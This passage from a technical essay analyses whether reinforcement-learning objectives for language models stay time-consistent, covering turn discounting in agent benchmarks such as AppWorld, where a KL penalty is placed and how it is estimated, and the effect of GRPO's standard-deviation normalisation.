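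Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) found the opposite when discounting per turn in *GEM*, a set of training environments for agents. They trained a model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. Smaller discount factors led to fewer turns. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the model learned binary search, the best strategy. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it repeated guesses and ran out of trials. Running out of trials is a failure under any discount factor, so the lower value seems to have helped the model learn to succeed as well as to finish in fewer turns.

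### Do discounts work with group comparisons?

When developers use GRPO on a task with many turns, they usually treat the whole interaction as a single action with a single reward. In *GEM*, Liu and colleagues argue that this is a drawback of GRPO because it effectively fixes $\gamma$ at 1 and so removes the incentive to finish quickly. They add that some developers compensate by tuning the maximum number of turns. Their own algorithm computes a separate discounted return for each turn.

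*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites both *GEM* and the practitioner's guide as arguing that a discount below 1 is incompatible with group-based training over many turns. But in *GEM*, Liu and colleagues wanted the discount and objected to the algorithm that left it out. Wang and Ammanabrolu's comparison in the guide used PPO, which is not a group-based method.

Standard GRPO cannot give different turns of one attempt different returns, but it can discount the single score it uses for each attempt. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds after 6 turns, another succeeds after 20, and two fail. With no discount, both successes have an advantage of 1. If the trainer multiplies each score by 0.95 for every turn taken, the scores become 0.74, 0.36, 0 and 0, and the successes have advantages of about 1.52 and 0.28, which restores the incentive to finish quickly. Ayoub and colleagues trained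 with GRPO this way, but discounted by reasoning tokens instead of turns.

Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, use a group-based method that gives each turn its own discounted return and normalizes these returns across all sampled attempts. On mathematics problems with at most three turns each, the average score was 45.4% with a discount factor of 0.5, 45.1% with 0.7, 46.9% with 0.9 and 46.2% with 1. They conclude that 0.9 gives the best balance.

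That conclusion is shaky because the comparison may mix two changes, the discount and partial rewards for failed attempts. The scores listed for $\gamma = 1$ are identical to those of another run in the same paper that lacked partial rewards, while the scores for 0.9 are identical to those of the full method, which included them. Between the two runs without partial rewards, adding the discount lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%. In any case, discounting can do little harm over three turns, because at 0.9 the first turn still receives 81% of the final reward.

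### The length tax on long tasks

Ma and colleagues tested discounting on much longer tasks, allowing up to 50 turns in AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model carries out requests by operating simulated apps. Their method, ProCredit, reruns a task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards any increase in the share passed, in addition to the final score for success. A turn's advantage is the sum of a term for the whole attempt and a term for the return from that turn onwards. The discount affects only the second term.

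They ran the same comparison with GiGPO, an earlier method from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025). GiGPO also adds a term for each turn to a term for the whole attempt, but it compares turns only with other turns taken from the same state. The table gives the percentage of AppWorld's standard test tasks that Qwen3.5 models of three sizes completed, averaged over three training runs.

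| Model size | ProCredit, $\gamma = 1$ | ProCredit, $\gamma = 0.95$ | GiGPO, $\gamma = 1$ | GiGPO, $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 71.53 | 68.48 | 64.66 | 64.53 |
| 9B | 78.15 | 68.20 | 75.30 | 69.77 |
| 35B | 78.65 | 65.13 | 74.40 | 56.99 |

At the smallest size, the difference is within or close to the variation between runs. At the two larger sizes, discounting lowers performance by 5 to 17 points, although the discounted ProCredit runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points at 35B.

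Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call a length tax. If an attempt includes an extra turn that changes nothing in the environment, every later reward arrives one turn later. The return of each earlier turn then falls by $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted value of those later rewards, or 5% of that value when $\gamma = 0.95$. The reduction is the same whether the extra turn was idle or was used to check the data before an irreversible step. In 92 to 94% of groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit. When Ma and colleagues recomputed the credit for the same attempts with $\gamma = 1$, this happened in 5 to 16% of groups.

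With the discount, the models learned to make shorter attempts, on average 9% shorter than GRPO's at 4B and 20% shorter at 9B. Without it, ProCredit's attempts stayed close to GRPO's in length. The 9B model's success rate on hard tasks fell from 19.4% to 9.8% as its attempts shrank from 31.2 turns to 24.1. On medium tasks it fell from 78.7% to 64.8%, and on easy ones from 95.2% to 88.6%. The 4B model's success rates fell less, and hardly at all on easy tasks.

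A discounted objective is supposed to trade some success for speed, but the 9B model seems to have given up too much success on hard tasks. Finishing those tasks 7.1 turns sooner raises the weight of a success by a factor of about 1.44, which does not make up for losing half the successes. On medium tasks the gain and loss roughly cancel out, and on easy ones the calculation favours the shorter attempts. The calculation is crude, since the average lengths include failures and it ignores the rewards for progress. It still suggests that the model learned to be brief on tasks where this increased the discounted reward and did the same on tasks where it did not, which would be a learning error on top of a changed goal.

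Discounting seems to help when extra turns are wasted, as in the guessing game, and to hurt when a task needs them.

### Where a discount breaks consistency

A return that counts only rewards within a fixed distance of the present has a constant horizon, and it can reverse preferences even with a single final reward. Suppose the return in the earlier example, with its branch at token 5,000, counts only the next 1,050 tokens. At the start, both routes end too far away to count. At token 4,900, the short route ends 200 tokens ahead and is worth 0.6, while the long one ends 1,100 tokens ahead and is worth nothing. At the branch, both endings fall within the horizon, and the long route is worth more, at 0.9 to 0.6. This shift from the short route to the long one is the opposite of the hyperbolic reversal. Adding a critic's estimate of everything beyond the cut-off removes the horizon from the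 objective, leaving only the critic's errors as a possible cause of reversal.

Combining two discount rates can also break consistency, and it is easier to overlook. *SIRI* (2026) writes out GiGPO's advantage as the attempt's term plus $\omega$ times the turn's term, where $\omega$ sets the balance between them. The attempt's term has no discount. As *AdaStep* (2026) notes, with a single final reward the return from turn $t$ is that reward times $\gamma^{T-t}$, where $T$ is the last turn. Leaving normalization aside, a success $n$ turns ahead therefore has the weight

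$$1 + \omega\gamma^{n}.$$

This weight depends only on delay and is not exponential, so by Strotz's result it cannot be time-consistent in general. Take $\omega = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, and suppose that at turn 30 the model can finish in 2 more turns with a 0.6 chance of success or in 20 more with a 0.75 chance. The long route has the higher value when computed from the start (0.81 against 0.72), but the short route has the higher value when computed from turn 30 (1.14 against 1.02).

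Ma and colleagues observe that a discount gives the two terms different objectives, and the reversal follows from that. How strongly the reversal affects a trained model is uncertain. GiGPO normalizes each term within its own group, so the balance between them varies from case to case. Liu and colleagues point out that when no state recurs, the turn-level term is zero and the method reduces to GRPO. This effect cannot be separated from the ordinary penalty on length using the AppWorld success rates. Ayoub and colleagues also add a discounted reward to an undiscounted one, but they compute the sum once for the whole response, so the balance does not shift during the episode.

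Either of two changes would remove the inconsistency from GiGPO's weights. The trainer could discount the whole attempt's score at the same rate, counting from the start, which makes every weight proportional to $\gamma^n$. Or the trainer could set $\gamma = 1$ throughout, but this discards some information about credit. In an example from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization*, an agent in a simulated web shop opens the wrong item, returns to the results page and then opens the right one. Both choices start from the same page and lead to the same success, so only the discount gives more credit to the right one, which came closer to the end.

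## The KL penalty

GiGPO's advantage mixes two discount rates. A KL penalty can have a similar effect if developers add it to the loss as a separate term, as GRPO does. The final reward then has a full horizon, but the penalty has a horizon of one token. Subtracting the penalty from the reward instead keeps the run time-consistent.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy $\pi$ from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

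$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A response that is twice as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to this average. The training objective to be maximized is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

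### Splitting the penalty into tokens

The penalty depends on how probable the policy makes a text and not only on the text itself, so the proof for final rewards doesn't cover it. Lesmana and Pun's investor, who dislikes variance, shows that a term depending on the whole spread of outcomes can cause reversals. The KL divergence avoids this because it splits into separate costs for each token. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Averaging each term over the possible next tokens gives the chain rule, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write as

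$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the prefix before token $t$. Each prefix's cost therefore counts in proportion to how often the policy reaches that prefix, just as the final reward does. Two policies that differ only after some prefix also have equal costs before it, so the proof from the ideal case carries over.

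### The best policy under the penalty

The remaining calculations use one example, with $\beta = 0.1$. The first token is *a* or *b*, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The rest of the response either succeeds and scores 1 or fails and scores 0. The reference policy succeeds 90% of the time after *a* and 1% of the time after *b*.

Let $V(s)$ be the highest value reachable from prefix $s$, counting the final score and the penalties still to come. For a finished text, $V$ is the score $R$. At any earlier prefix, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(V(sa)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

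$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(V(sa)-V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{V(sa)/\beta}.$$

The second equation is the soft Bellman equation. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective shows that, for any policy $\pi$, the expected next value minus the penalty at $s$ equals $V(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$. This divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is best. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same identity for whole responses in *Soft Policy Optimization*. They also explain that the equation is "soft" because it becomes the maximum over next tokens as $\beta$ approaches zero and the average under the reference policy as $\beta$ grows.

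Applying the equation repeatedly until the end of the text gives the best policy over whole responses:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, a success multiplies the reference probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,026. The average multiplier is about 19,824 after *a* and 221 after *b*, so the best policy picks *a* with probability 0.989. The values are 0.921 at the prompt, 0.989 after *a* (the match is a coincidence) and 0.540 after *b*. The value after *b* is low even though the best policy succeeds there 99.6% of the time, because raising the success rate from 1% costs 0.456 in penalties.

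Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*(a\mid s)$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = V(sa)-V(s).$$

When the changes in value are summed over any stretch of text, the intermediate values cancel and leave only the difference between the end and the start, a relation called path consistency. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a training method that can use old data, because the relation holds along any sequence of actions, whatever produced it. In the example, the value changes by 0.068 and then 0.011 when the model chooses *a* and succeeds, and by −0.381 and then 0.460 when it chooses *b* and succeeds. Both routes add up to 0.079, the rise from 0.921 to 1.

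Path consistency can also be used to test whether a trained model is optimal. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that at the optimum, the score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the same for every response to a prompt. In *Advantage Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove a token-level version. Only the optimal policy equals the reference policy times $\exp(A/\beta)$ at every prefix, where $A$ is the policy's own advantage with penalties included.

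The test needs the actual rewards because internal agreement is as uninformative here as it was in the ideal case. Cohen and colleagues show that if the values come from the model's own log-ratios, every model satisfies the soft Bellman equation and path consistency at every token before the last. *From r to Q* likewise proves that any language model is optimal for some reward under a KL penalty.

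### The penalty in the reward

Consider the best policy from the prompt, but only for responses that begin with some prefix $s$. All their probabilities share the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)/Z(x)$, which cancels when the probabilities after $s$ are rescaled to sum to 1. The result is

$$\pi^*(y\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z(s)},$$

which is also the best policy for a new problem that starts at $s$. Replanning partway through a response therefore reproduces the original plan. The penalty changes the goal, since some score may now be worth giving up to stay near the reference policy, but the goal remains consistent.

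Putting the penalty in the reward optimizes this objective. In the token-level PPO described in *From r to Q*, every token receives its own penalty and the last token also receives the score, so the return from any token includes all the penalties still to come. A discount factor below 1 would also be consistent if it applied equally to the score and the penalties, as in the general objective used by Do and colleagues.

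The direction of the divergence also matters, because a penalty on the forward KL over whole responses, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}},\pi)$, is time-inconsistent even when the optimization is exact. The forward KL averages over responses from the reference policy, so its chain rule weights each prefix by how often the reference policy reaches it, while the expected reward weights each prefix by how often the trained policy does. The balance between reward and penalty therefore depends on the prefix where optimization starts. Tang and Munos give the optimum for a forward penalty as $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - R(y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, the best plan made at the prompt succeeds after *b* with probability 0.18, but solving the problem again at *b* gives a new $\lambda$ and a success probability of 0.90.

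### The penalty in the loss

GRPO instead adds an estimate of each token's divergence to the loss, and the software differentiates it with the prefix held fixed. Tang and Munos compare this with the full gradient. Let $\delta_t$ be the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for token $t$. Then

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t\Big(\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}\delta_j\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

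The first term in the brackets penalizes a token for its own divergence. The inner sum penalizes it for the divergence that follows, because each token helps determine which prefixes the model reaches later. Divergence before token $t$ drops out because token $t$ cannot affect it. The separate loss term supplies, at best, only the first of these penalties. Yao and colleagues prove that the second is also missing for a broad family of divergences, even when every sample comes from the current policy.

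The omission gives the penalty a constant horizon of one token. When training adjusts token $t$, the final reward has full weight however far away it is, the penalty at $t$ has full weight, and the penalty at $t+1$ has none. When training adjusts token $t+1$, the final reward and the penalty at $t+1$ both have full weight, so these weights fail Lattimore and Hutter's criterion.

Suppose training in the example uses the correct gradient of each token's own divergence. After the first token, no further choices remain, so the policy settles on the same success rates as before, almost 100% after *a* and 99.6% after *b*. The choice of first token depends only on the gap between these rates, about 0.0045, because this gradient ignores the penalty of 0.456 that follows *b*. The gap divided by $\beta$ shifts the log-odds toward *a* by 0.045, so the policy picks *a* with probability 0.511 instead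 of 0.989.

| | Penalty in the reward | Correct local gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of *a* | 0.989 | 0.511 |
| Chance of success | 0.99995 | 0.998 |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | 0.79 | 2.28 |
| Expected score minus $\beta$ times the divergence | 0.921 | 0.770 |

Both policies nearly always succeed. The local penalty's main failure is that it lets the policy drift almost three times as far from the reference policy, when its purpose is to limit that drift. *From r to Q* implies that the local policy is optimal for some other reward. That reward is 0.445 higher for a success after *b* than for one after *a*. The difference is exactly the extra penalty that follows *b*, so the policy behaves as if that penalty were added back to the reward.

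If success after *b* is rarer, the preference between succeeding for certain and following the reference policy after *b* can reverse outright. Suppose the reference policy succeeds after *b* only once in a million attempts. Evaluated at the first token, where the later penalty doesn't count, certain success is worth 1 and following the reference policy is worth almost nothing. Evaluated at the second token, certain success carries a penalty of 1.38 and is worth −0.38, so following the reference policy is better.

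Training still credits the first token based on what the policy actually writes next. The policy therefore resembles the sophisticated agent at the gym rather than a naive agent that expects to keep to its earlier plan. Unlike the sophisticated agent, however, it does not account for the penalties its later choices will incur.

Unlimited data and exact computation would still leave the probability of *a* at 0.511, so the difference between the local gradient and a consistent objective's gradient is not estimation error in the sense of the four verdicts. The calculation assumes that training converges and that each prefix has its own adjustable probabilities. Early in training, *b* nearly always fails, so the reward pushes strongly towards *a*, and a run that stops early may end before the probability returns to 0.511. Training may also fail to converge. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025)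 warn in *A Comedy of Estimators* that updates which do not follow the gradient of any single objective may be unstable near an optimum.

### Errors from the estimators

The local penalty is often wrong in a second way, unrelated to its horizon. An exact divergence at each position requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which is computationally demanding, so most developers estimate it from the sampled token alone. Three common estimators are k1, k2 and k3. They behave as follows when samples come from the current policy, where $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token.

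| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient when placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\log w$ | correct | zero |
| k2 | $\tfrac12(\log w)^2$ | biased | correct for the token's own KL |
| k3 | $w-1-\log w$ | correct | that of the forward KL |

The gradient of k1 averages to zero because token probabilities must sum to 1, so their changes cancel. Differentiating k1 therefore adds noise but no penalty. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) restates the result that k2 has the right gradient even though it estimates the wrong value, and uses this to build losses that can also learn from old data.

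GRPO estimates the KL divergence with k3, which includes the term $w-1$ to reduce noise. This term averages zero, but Tang and Munos show that it produces all of the penalty's effect on training. Multiplying it by 5 would make the penalty five times as strong without changing the average estimate.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, repair k3 by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's probability to a frozen copy of that probability. This ratio always equals 1, but its gradient supplies the part missing from k3's gradient, so the value and the local gradient become correct. The repaired k3 and k2 still leave out the future term. Including that term does not correct for samples from an outdated policy, which Yao and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

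In the example, using k3 in the loss gives *a* a probability of 0.69, closer to the true optimum than the 0.511 from a correct local gradient. The forward KL limits the success rate after *b* to 90%, so the gap in rewards at the first token is larger. One error partly offsets the other here, but this isn't guaranteed in other cases.

KL estimators behave differently when they are part of the reward, because the algorithm then multiplies their value by the gradient of the log-probability instead of differentiating them. In this case, k1 gives the correct gradient of the whole penalty, but k3 doesn't.

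### Does the future term help in practice?

Tang and Munos isolated the future term most cleanly in an experiment without a reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence between them. With k3 in the loss, the divergence barely fell. It fell with a correct local gradient, and faster when they added the future term, especially with methods that reduce noise. When they trained an 8B model on mathematics problems with a reward, k3 in the loss and a gradient for the correct direction of the KL gave about the same reward at each level of divergence. The model stayed close to its reference policy, where the forward and reverse KL nearly coincide. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that the gradients of the forward and reverse KL agree to first order when the two models' next-token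 distributions are close.

Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss. Runs with k1 in the loss were often unstable, and runs with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on college science questions.

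These gains don't isolate the effect of the horizon, because moving from k3 in the loss to k1 in the reward also changes the direction of the divergence. A run with k2 in the loss would have separated the two effects, but Shah and colleagues left k2 out of their study.

Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite, the local penalty, for reasoning and agent tasks, where texts are long and rewards are reliable. On question-answering with a search engine, WARP, an earlier method with a penalty over the whole sequence, averaged 10.6% across seven datasets. GRPO averaged 31.2%, and GRPO with the same kind of moving reference policy as WARP averaged 34.8%. Other differences between WARP and GRPO may explain part of the gap.

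A plausible reason to prefer the local penalty is that it is less noisy. The future term for an early token in a response of 10,000 tokens is a sum of thousands of log-ratios, and the token hardly affects most of them. Zucchet and Linderman note that distillation and reinforcement learning usually ignore how a model's choices change its later text, which biases the gradient but greatly reduces its variance.

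Yao and colleagues tested the future term within GRPO. Their method, FRPO, computes the group-relative advantage from the score alone and then, for each token, subtracts $\beta$ times the sum of log-ratios from that token to the end. FRPO applies the penalty after normalization because subtracting it from the reward before normalization made training collapse at all three model sizes. They attribute the collapse to the nonlinear objective that GRPO's normalization creates. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

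| Qwen3 base model | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| 4B | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| 30B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO did better than the local penalty on all six benchmarks at 30B. At 4B, the local penalty did better on four, including AIME 2025, a small set of competition problems, where it scored 50.9% to FRPO's 42.2%. At 1.7B, the local penalty did better on two, one by only 0.15 points. The 4B model with the local penalty also scored higher on AIME 2025 than any of the 30B models, so results on this benchmark may depend heavily on the particular run.

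FRPO uses the k1 estimator, whereas GRPO implementations usually use k3, so this difference may also affect the comparison. On the 1.7B model, a version of FRPO that summed k3 terms averaged 52.4%, about the same as with k1. This suggests that the estimator does not explain FRPO's small advantage at that size.

The future term clearly helps control the divergence. Its effect on accuracy is less certain, and in long responses the noise it adds may outweigh the benefit.

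### Small penalties, entropy bonuses and moving references

Many runs use a very small penalty or none. The problem disappears when $\beta = 0$, a setting that *SmartThinker* (2026) mentions as a way to avoid computing the reference probabilities. Other recent methods keep the local penalty, including *iGRPO* (2026), which uses k3 in the loss. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive $\beta$ to prevent collapse when training all of a model's parameters. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with outdated samples, a penalty of 0.005 stabilized training.

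With a small $\beta$, the inconsistency remains but barely lowers the intended objective. With $\beta = 0.001$ in the example, the true optimum picks *a* with probability 0.989, while the local penalty eventually leads to 0.5. This difference lowers the intended objective by only 0.0016, compared with 0.15 at $\beta = 0.1$. An audit should therefore record the size of the penalty as well as where it is applied.

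The same question of placement applies to entropy bonuses. These reward a policy for spreading its probability over several actions and, apart from a constant at each step, are equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. A bonus included in the return is consistent, but one applied only at the current step has a one-step horizon. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) compared the two on Atari games and found that the version with future entropy performed as well or possibly better, even with settings tuned for the other version. In language models, including the bonus in the return can also shift the goal toward longer responses, because each additional token can earn more of it.

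Some developers replace the reference policy during training. This changes the goal between updates, but if the reference stays fixed within an episode, consistency still depends on where the penalty is applied. If training reaches the optimum with the penalty in the reward, and the developer makes that policy the new reference, the next optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(R/\beta)$ again. Relative to the original model, the multiplier is then $\exp(2R/\beta)$, as if $\beta$ had been half as large. After many resets, the penalty does very little to keep the policy close to the original model.

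Zhang and Ba's moving reference does this gradually by averaging the model's recent parameters. The penalty then mainly limits how fast the policy changes rather than how far it ends up from the starting model. This improved GRPO on their search tasks, but it does little to preserve the original model's behaviour if that is what the developer wanted the penalty for.

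## Group-relative advantages and normalisation

Yao and colleagues attributed the collapse of their KL-in-reward runs to GRPO's normalisation, so the advantage formula needs to be checked separately. Subtracting the group's mean score and giving every token in a response the same advantage do not change the goal. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does change it, and can make it inconsistent if the trainer also forms groups partway through episodes.

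### One advantage for every token

In the three-token tree from the ideal case, the true advantages of the tokens in the failed response *bab* are −0.15, +0.2 and −0.5, the amounts by which they changed the expected score. With a large group and no division, GRPO gives each token the sum of these advantages, −0.45, so it penalizes the second token even though that token was a good choice.

The shared advantages are not Bellman-consistent. True advantages average zero at every prefix, but after *b* the shared advantage averages −0.15 overall, with an average of 0.05 over responses that continue with *a* and −0.35 over those that continue with *b*.

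The gradient is still right on average, as it is for any response-level score. After *b*, the true advantages of *a* and *b* are +0.2 and −0.2. The shared advantages are both 0.15 lower because this prefix is worse than the prompt by that amount. Adding the same amount to every token's advantage doesn't change the average gradient, so only the gap of 0.4 between the tokens matters, and it is the same in both cases.

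Each response also counts in its own baseline, which could have caused a bias. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that it only rescales the advantage:

$$R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the mean score of the other responses. Since $b_i$ doesn't depend on response $i$, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In groups of eight, every update is therefore 7/8 of its proper size, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for this. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) arrives at the same factor for the gradient of the success rate.

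Clipping disrupts this cancellation. Han and Hu show that once an algorithm limits the probability ratios, adding a constant to every reward changes the expected gradient, so the offset of −0.15 should change it too. This is an error in learning, like the noise from sharing one score among thousands of tokens, and it doesn't change how the objective ranks the remaining options.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

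Let $p$ be the policy's chance of success on a prompt where the score is 1 or 0. In a large group, the mean score is close to $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The baseline has no average effect, so the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

The last step follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, 2025) and Yao and colleagues both derive this result. GRPO on 0/1 scores therefore performs gradient ascent on $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than on the success rate $p$.

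The arcsine function rises from 0 to $\pi$ as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. Its slope is 2 at a success rate of 0.5, 3.33 at 0.1 or 0.9, and about 10 at 0.01 or 0.99. An extra percentage point of success therefore raises the function more on prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), omits the division by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick calculate from the measured solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that this division raises extreme prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

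Real groups are too small to follow the arcsine exactly. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, Bay and Yearick prove that the update equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over correct and incorrect responses. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation, and it is zero when all responses agree. At a success rate of 5%, two thirds of groups of eight contain no success at all, and the average update is only 54% of its large-group value. Reaching 95% takes 69 responses, compared with 11 at a success rate of 50%. Small groups therefore flatten the steep ends of the arcsine. On the same set of problems, 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more.

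Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards affects only the step size on a single prompt, but it changes the goal when prompts share a network, because training may give up several points of success on a medium prompt to gain fewer on a hard one. Some developers may want this. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised success on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled. The changed goal remains time-consistent if the trainer forms groups only at prompts, because an increasing function of the success rate ranks the policies for any one prompt in the same order as the success rate does.

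### Curved functions of an expected score

A control theorist would still be concerned about the arcsine because it is a non-linear function of the expected score. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, list such functions among the reasons why Bellman's principle can fail. The expected score at a prompt is the average of the expected scores at later prefixes. As *A Nash-Type Fictitious Game Framework to Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control Problems* (2019) points out, this averaging rule does not hold for non-linear functions of an expectation, so a controller faces different objectives at different times.

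Investors who dislike variance are the classic case, and *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) traces their inconsistency to this failure. Suppose an investor values a plan at its mean payoff minus 0.045 times its variance. A coin toss pays 10 on heads. On tails, the investor chooses between a certain 4 and an even gamble on 10 or 0. Before the toss, planning to gamble is worth 6.66 and planning to take the 4 is worth 6.60. After tails, the gamble is worth only 3.88, so the investor takes the 4. The preference changes because the variance before the toss includes the gap between the mean payoffs on heads and tails, which the gamble narrows, and this gap no longer counts after the toss.

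The same thing can happen in training. Suppose a tool result sends the model to one of two branches with equal chance, and its success rates there are 0.5 and 0.1. A small change to the parameters raises the first rate by 0.04 and lowers the second by 0.03. Judged from the prompt, the change helps, because overall success rises from 0.30 to 0.305 and the arcsine rises with it. But if the trainer treats each branch as a separate prompt with its own large group, the gain counts for 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 and the loss for 3.33 × 0.03 = 0.10, so the change is a net loss.

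Group size determines how strong this effect is. The table shows Bay and Yearick's exact expression applied to the example and averaged over the two branches.

| Advantage used at each branch | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at 0.1 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 1 | 1 | +0.005 |
| Division, groups of 8 | 1.86 | 2.33 | +0.002 |
| Division, groups of 16 | 1.93 | 2.85 | −0.004 |
| Division, very large groups | 2 | 3.33 | −0.010 |

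A conflict also requires a trade-off between branches. If the policy could adjust each branch separately and there were no KL penalty, training would push both success rates towards 1, and every step would also raise the success rate from the prompt. Two policies that differ only after one prefix always rank the same way from the prompt as from that prefix. Shared parameters create trade-offs because one update changes the model's behaviour in both branches.

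A KL penalty creates them even when every prefix has its own parameters. Suppose the rates of 0.5 and 0.1 are the reference policy's, and the objective is the arcsine minus 2 times the KL divergence, a large penalty chosen for illustration. The best plan made at the prompt succeeds 73% of the time in one branch and 23% in the other. Replanning at each branch raises these rates to 76% and 26%. They differ because the plan made at the prompt uses the arcsine's slope at the overall success rate for both branches, while replanning uses the slope at each branch's own success rate.

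Some trainers form groups partway through episodes. GiGPO, for example, groups turns by recurring environment state. In *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a Minecraft agent in two stages, first with groups of four responses to a single recorded step and then with groups of four whole episodes. The change in normalisation matters little here because the reward also changes, from matching the recorded action to finishing the task.

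An evaluator who remembers the branch not taken can, in principle, remain consistent. *Bellman equation and viscosity solutions for mean-field stochastic control problem* (2015) shows that dynamic programming works for such objectives if the state variable is the whole distribution of possible states rather than only the one that occurred. *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems* (2016) restores consistency in a mean-variance problem by letting one of the objective's parameters change over time, but calculating the right values requires the optimal plan. GRPO is simpler to fix, because the trainer can either leave out the division at branches or divide by the prompt's standard deviation there too. Both changes give the branches the same slope.

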